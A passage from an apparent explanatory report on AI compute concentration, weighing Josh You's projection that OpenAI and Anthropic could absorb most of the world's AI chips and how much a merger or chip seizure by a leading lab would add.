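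The advantage lasts only if the merged project keeps buying chips as fast as the separate labs would have, even without rivals to push it. Public money might sustain that pace, but the project's growth would then depend on annual budgets.

### Could two labs absorb most of the world's compute?

Writing for Epoch AI in May 2026, Josh You argued that OpenAI and Anthropic could take over most of the world's AI compute within a few years. Together they had 15% to 20% of the running total at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's stock grows threefold, their share rises by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching 80% within five.

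If all five labs kept growing as fast as they did in 2025, they would run out of room to increase their share of the world's chips sooner. They used 38% of the world's running AI chips at the end of that year, assuming a one-quarter installation lag, and their combined compute had grown 4.2-fold during it. If that pace continued while the world's total grew threefold a year, they would be using every AI chip by late 2028. That is impossible because Google's and Meta's recommender systems alone need some of those chips, so the labs' growth would have to slow before then.

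After that, the labs could grow only as fast as chip production allowed. Josh You calculates that keeping up fourfold growth would then require more than doubling capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. He thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. He doesn't expect progress to stop, because even constant spending would add to the stock of chips for years, and labs could still improve their models with the chips they had.

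His projection extrapolates from only two years of data, as he acknowledges, and long-term contracts tie up many of the chips the labs would need. OpenAI's own plans also suggest slower growth. To reach 12 GW, or about 14.5 million H100e, by the end of 2027, it would need to grow only 2.9-fold a year. The world's stock has recently grown about 2.6-fold a year, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If OpenAI grew 2.9-fold a year and the world's stock 2.6-fold, OpenAI's share would take more than six years to double. More efficient chips could shorten this, since 12 GW would then provide more than 14.5 million H100e.

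If Josh You is right, a merger of the labs would add proportionally less each year. At the end of 2025, the world's running chips had 9.2 times the computing power of OpenAI's. If OpenAI's computing power grows fourfold a year and the world's grows threefold, that multiple falls to 6.9 at the end of 2026, 5.2 at the end of 2027 and 2.9 at the end of 2029. Adding every other chip in the world to OpenAI's fleet would then increase its computing power proportionally less than adding the other four labs' chips would have in 2025.

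The ratio for the five labs would fall too. If OpenAI and Anthropic have equal computing power at the end of 2026, and then grow fourfold a year while the other three grow threefold, the ratio would drop from 3.4 to 2.8 by the end of 2028. If those growth rates continued, it would approach 2, because the two equally large labs would hold nearly all of the total.

A smaller multiple could still save more time if growth slows. If the two leading labs each had 40% of the world's compute, and one of them seized all the AI chips it didn't already have, it would have 2.5 times as much compute as before. If growth had slowed to twofold a year, the lab would need 16 months to reach that level alone. By comparison, a 3.5-fold increase takes 11 months at fourfold growth.
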